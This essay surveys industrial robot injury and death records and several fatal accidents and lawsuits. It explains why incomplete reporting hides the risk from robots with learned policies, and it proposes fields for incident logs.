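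Even deaths are hard to count. The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) had earlier reported 61 robot-related deaths for 1992 to 2015, according to Business Insurance's *Robot safety works both ways*. Layne, who also worked at NIOSH, found only 41, over a period two years longer. *Robot Safety, Everything But Routine* (Anandan, 2015) describes a search of OSHA's reports that found 27 deaths between 1984 and 2013. Different definitions and search terms probably explain much of the disagreement.

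Searching for the word "robot" also produces false matches. The third entry in OSHA's *Accident Search Results* for that keyword is about an employee who died of natural causes. In the first entry, which is more relevant, a robot arm crushed a worker's chest in February 2024.

### Clearing jams and making repairs

At least 24 of the 41 US deaths happened during maintenance. The descriptions of 17 of those 24 deaths include the type of maintenance, and in 12 of the 17 the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. The remaining 17 of the 41 deaths didn't necessarily happen during normal operation, because their descriptions may have omitted what the worker was doing.

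In Korea, 46% of robot accidents happened during operation, 43% during maintenance and 11% during installation or preparation. Lee and colleagues explain that the accidents during operation involved abnormal jobs, such as removing a foreign object without properly stopping the robot. An older chapter of OSHA's Technical Manual cites Swedish and Japanese studies in which many accidents happened during programming, testing, setup or repair. Undisturbed production therefore seems to account for a minority of robot accidents, although no source gives an exact figure.

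This matters for learned policies because a policy's mistakes can send people into the cell. If the example arm drops a part or jams a drawer in 1% of its 960 daily deliveries, somebody has to go in about ten times a day. At a rate of 0.1%, it would be about once a day. The dropped parts may be harmless, but each visit exposes a worker to the arm during the kind of task in which many of the recorded deaths occurred.

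The records seldom show which safeguard was missing or bypassed. In Ohio, 336 claims involved a robot without a cage and 150 involved one with a cage, but the researchers couldn't tell for the other 590. A cell, cage or light curtain appears in only 10 of the 41 US death descriptions. Sanders and colleagues conclude that workplaces need guards as well as collision-avoidance systems that can detect individual hands and feet. A scanner that detects legs near the floor wouldn't meet that need.

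Lee and colleagues attribute 237 of the 369 Korean accidents directly to unsafe behaviour, including 148 in which somebody entered or reached into a dangerous place. They argue that risk assessments should pay more attention to stress, fatigue and other personal factors. Tight deadlines surely encourage people to reach into running machines, but classifying these accidents as behaviour can hide a design problem, because an interlocked guard should stop the robot when somebody reaches in. The integrator can also change the guard much more reliably than it can reduce workers' stress or fatigue.

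### Where the safeguards failed

The first robot-related death in the United States happened on 25 January 1979 at a Ford factory in Michigan. The automated inventory system had a problem that day, as Posch (2026) recounts in *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood*. An arm that retrieved parts from shelves struck a worker and kept working. According to Layne, half an hour passed before anybody found him. The arm could do its job whether or not a person was in the way, which is still true of many policies today.

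A death in 2015 shows how a more modern safeguard can fail. Schoonover and colleagues describe the official investigation, by Washington State's fatality assessment program, of a driverless forklift at a water bottling company:

1. A piece of plastic, probably torn from a pallet, caught on the vehicle's forks. The sensors detected an obstruction, so the vehicle stopped and sounded an alarm.
2. A 45-year-old dock coordinator went to help. The manufacturer's instructions required an emergency stop before anyone removed an obstruction, but investigators believe he didn't use it.
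3. He probably bent or knelt under the raised forks, outside the area that the sensor covered.
4. When the plastic was gone, the vehicle automatically resumed work. The forks came down and crushed him against it.

The vehicle's control system allowed it to move once the sensor no longer detected an obstruction. That would have been reasonable if the sensor had covered every place where the vehicle could hurt someone. The investigators recommended written procedures, training and spot checks, which an employer can introduce without redesigning the vehicle. A manufacturer could do better by designing the vehicle so that someone must restart it from a position with a clear view of the forks.

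A robot with a learned policy could repeat this accident if it resumes whenever its camera no longer detects a person, because the worker may be crouching behind the arm.

In February 2019, a worker troubleshooting a laser entered the machine and closed its interlocked door. The robot arm then struck the worker and ruptured their intestines. The door switch could detect only whether the door was closed, not whether anyone was inside. OSHA's four-sentence summary, which The Machine Record reproduces in *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm*, leaves out why the arm moved and whether anyone had isolated its power.

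The trade publication ISHN describes an employer who defended relying on an interlocked gate. The employer argued that somebody would have to close the gate and press several buttons before the machine could move, and that a person inside would notice. Unlike locking the power off, that safeguard works only if the person inside is free to look up and has time to get out.

ISHN also describes the death of a 29-year-old man in Michigan in 2001. He had just changed the mould on an injection-moulding machine and was apparently looking for tools he had left behind. He climbed onto a guard and leaned over the machine, and a robot on an overhead gantry struck his head during its cycle.

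None of these accidents depended on the robot moving unusually. In the 2001 and 2015 accidents, the machine moved in its usual way while someone was where its designers hadn't planned for a person to be. A learned policy could also make a robot move in unusual ways, but more predictable movement would not have prevented either death.

### Lawsuits over newer robots

The best-known dispute about humanoid safety is a wrongful-dismissal lawsuit that doesn't concern a reported accident. Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the American humanoid maker Figure AI, sued the company on 21 November 2025. He alleges that Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns with its executives (Bloomberg Law, *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks*, 2025). He says he had warned them that the robots were powerful enough to fracture a human skull (Ngo, *Engineer says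 he was fired*, 2025).

Gruendel also alleges that executives "gutted" a safety plan he had prepared before a funding round. Figure denies wrongdoing. According to Robotics and Automation News (2025), a spokesperson said the company had dismissed him for "poor performance" and would dispute the allegations in court.

Many ordinary industrial robots are strong enough to break bones, so the claim about skull fractures is less surprising than it sounds. It matters more whether Figure had measures to keep people away from that force, and whether it abandoned them. A court could decide why Figure dismissed Gruendel without settling either question.

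The case is still relevant to learned policies because Figure's Helix system is designed to learn from demonstrations, according to DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025). But the case provides no evidence about how often such a system injures people. OECD's *Lawsuit Alleges Figure AI's Humanoid Robots Pose Lethal Safety Risks* (2025) is an entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards, with an AI-generated summary. Anyone who counted such entries as accidents would be counting allegations about what might happen.

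Two other lawsuits do allege injuries. Peter Hinterdobler, a robotics technician, is suing Tesla and the robot maker Fanuc for $51 million over a July 2023 incident. According to Manufacturing Dive, he alleges in the complaint that he was helping to disassemble a Fanuc robot when its arm struck him "suddenly and without warning". *Tesla factory technician sues for $51 million* (Rohrlich, 2025) reports that he was knocked unconscious and has about $1 million in medical bills. If his account is accurate, this was another injury during maintenance, and stored energy could have contributed more to the injury than the robot's program did.

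In the other case, a parking attendant in Arizona alleges that a food delivery robot from Starship Technologies knocked her to the ground in the autumn of 2023, according to KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026). News of the lawsuit came in July 2026, almost three years later. By then, a developer might have updated the robot's software dozens of times, and an investigator would need the version it was running at the time of the alleged collision.

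### Why few reports don't imply a low rate

A count of injuries is weak evidence of danger without a measure of exposure, such as the hours people spent within reach of a robot. Suresh and colleagues found that annual robot-related claims in Ohio fell by 51% between 2001 and 2020, and suggest that better safety standards may have helped. That is plausible, but they couldn't calculate rates because they lacked reliable employee numbers. Fewer workers or more self-insured employers could also have reduced the count.

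US deaths stayed at seven to nine in each five-year period (six years for the first), while annual robot installations worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. Deaths per robot may well have fallen, but worldwide installations are a poor substitute for the hours American workers spent near robots.

People's exposure to humanoids is probably still low. Most humanoids work in confined industrial spaces such as car factories and warehouses, according to Digital Journal's *US government bans humanoid robots manufactured abroad* (2026). Claims Journal reported in September that Agility's robots had operated for 65,000 hours. Even if people had stood beside the robots throughout and nobody had been hurt, that record would rule out only injury rates above about one per 21,700 hours, at 95% confidence. For somebody who worked beside a robot for 2,000 hours a year, that is about one injury every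 11 years.

Incomplete reporting further reduces the number of identifiable cases. If 1,000 arms with learned policies each run for 4,000 hours a year, with people within reach 5% of the time, that makes 200,000 hours of exposure a year. At one injury per 50,000 hours of exposure, four people would be hurt each year. If half of the injuries reach a database and one report in ten mentions the learned policy, the expected number of identifiable cases is 0.2 a year, and there is an 82% chance of having none in a given year.

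The fractions in this example are invented, but losses are likely at both stages. Suresh and colleagues point out that workers may not file a claim because they fear retaliation or don't understand the system. When workers do file, the description of the incident is usually one to three sentences long. For the US deaths from 1992 to 2004, only about half of the descriptions named the type of robot, though this rose to 91% in later years.

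OSHA's Form 301, the standard US injury report, has fields for what the worker was doing, what happened, what the injury was, and what object or substance caused it, but none for the type of controller, the software version or the objective the robot was pursuing. US injury databases also had no separate code for robots when Layne wrote, although the Bureau of Labor Statistics was considering one. A code would make robot injuries easier to count but wouldn't separate those involving learned policies from those involving task programs.

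Incident records can leave out much of the detail of an injury. At Tesla's factory in Austin, a robot gripped a worker until a colleague pressed an emergency stop, and the worker then fell down a scrap-metal chute, bleeding, according to an account from The Information that Fortune (2023) repeats. Tesla's injury report to the county described a "laceration, cut or open wound" from a robot. Tesla did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

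### How the knife injury would appear

The records are particularly bad at capturing wrong-object failures because they classify an injury by the object that caused it. If the example arm delivered the craft knife and the worker cut a finger, the employer might reasonably report a knife cut. A researcher who searched for "robot" would miss the case unless the description mentioned the arm. The severe injury reports would exclude it unless the worker lost part of the finger or was admitted to hospital. Even a careful investigator might find that every safety function had worked and conclude that the worker should have looked at what the arm was delivering.

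An employer who recorded near misses would find the problem much sooner. Under the earlier assumptions, the arm opens a wrong drawer about 19 times in 20 working days, and an update that triples the rate would raise this to about 58, which would be obvious to anyone counting. Even at the higher rate, there is a 75% chance that nobody is cut in those 20 days, so an employer who recorded only injuries would probably not notice the change.

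Counting near misses requires a definition. The integrator might include every time the robot handles the wrong object, every protective stop with a person nearby and every time a worker pulls a hand away. The robot can log the first two automatically if something other than the policy identifies the object. Asking workers to report when they pull a hand away will produce an undercount.

### What a useful report would record

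Suresh and colleagues suggest that reports include the robot's model number, and Sanders and colleagues call for more structured and detailed descriptions. Both changes would help with any robot. For a robot with a learned policy, an investigator would also need to reconstruct the task the policy was given, the actions it commanded and how the safety system responded. The following fields would cover most of this information.

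| Field | What it could establish in the knife case |
|---|---|
| Policy and reward versions | Whether wrong drawers became more common after an update |
| Instruction | Whether the worker asked for a housing or for something sharp |
| Policy's commands | Whether the policy chose the wrong drawer or the arm failed to follow its commands |
| Filter actions | Whether a safety filter changed the movement |
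| Safety-function state | Which limits and zones were active, and whether a stop occurred |
| Held object | What the arm was holding and which way the blade pointed |
| Activity and guards | Whether this was production, clearing or maintenance, and whether anyone had bypassed a guard |

Incident records should identify the object the robot was holding from a photograph or a separate sensor. If the policy mistook the knife drawer for the housing drawer, its own log might show that it delivered a housing when it had picked up a knife.

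The reward version is useful in an incident record even when the robot runs a frozen policy and doesn't carry the reward model, because several policies may have been trained on the same reward. If cells in different factories start opening wrong drawers, a shared reward version could explain why, and the developer could warn other customers before anyone else is hurt.

A version number is useful only if the developer keeps the files it refers to. An investigator who has the weights can run the policy on the recorded camera images and check whether it produces the same movement. For a diffusion policy, the log should also include the random starting noise, since the policy may otherwise produce a different movement from the same images.

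The amount of data is manageable. Recording seven joint commands 500 times a second, at four bytes each, takes about 50 megabytes an hour. Camera images take far more, but the robot could keep only the last few minutes and save them after a stop, a wrong object or an injury. European law requires some machines to record the decisions of their safety systems, so adding other fields, such as the instruction and the held object, would be voluntary for an integrator.

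Companies may be reluctant to keep a detailed log because it could help an injured worker sue them. Workers may also object to an employer storing recordings of their voices and movements. Limiting the log to short periods around an event would reduce this second problem. The voluntary, anonymous investigations that NIOSH already conducts are a reasonable model for addressing companies' fear of lawsuits, since other companies can learn from them without knowing where an accident happened.

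For each policy version, individual reports should come with the total hours the robot ran and the total hours people spent within its reach. The cell's scanner could supply the second figure by logging how long somebody was in its field. Readers could then distinguish ten wrong-object injuries in a million shared hours from ten in 10,000, which is a rate 100 times higher.
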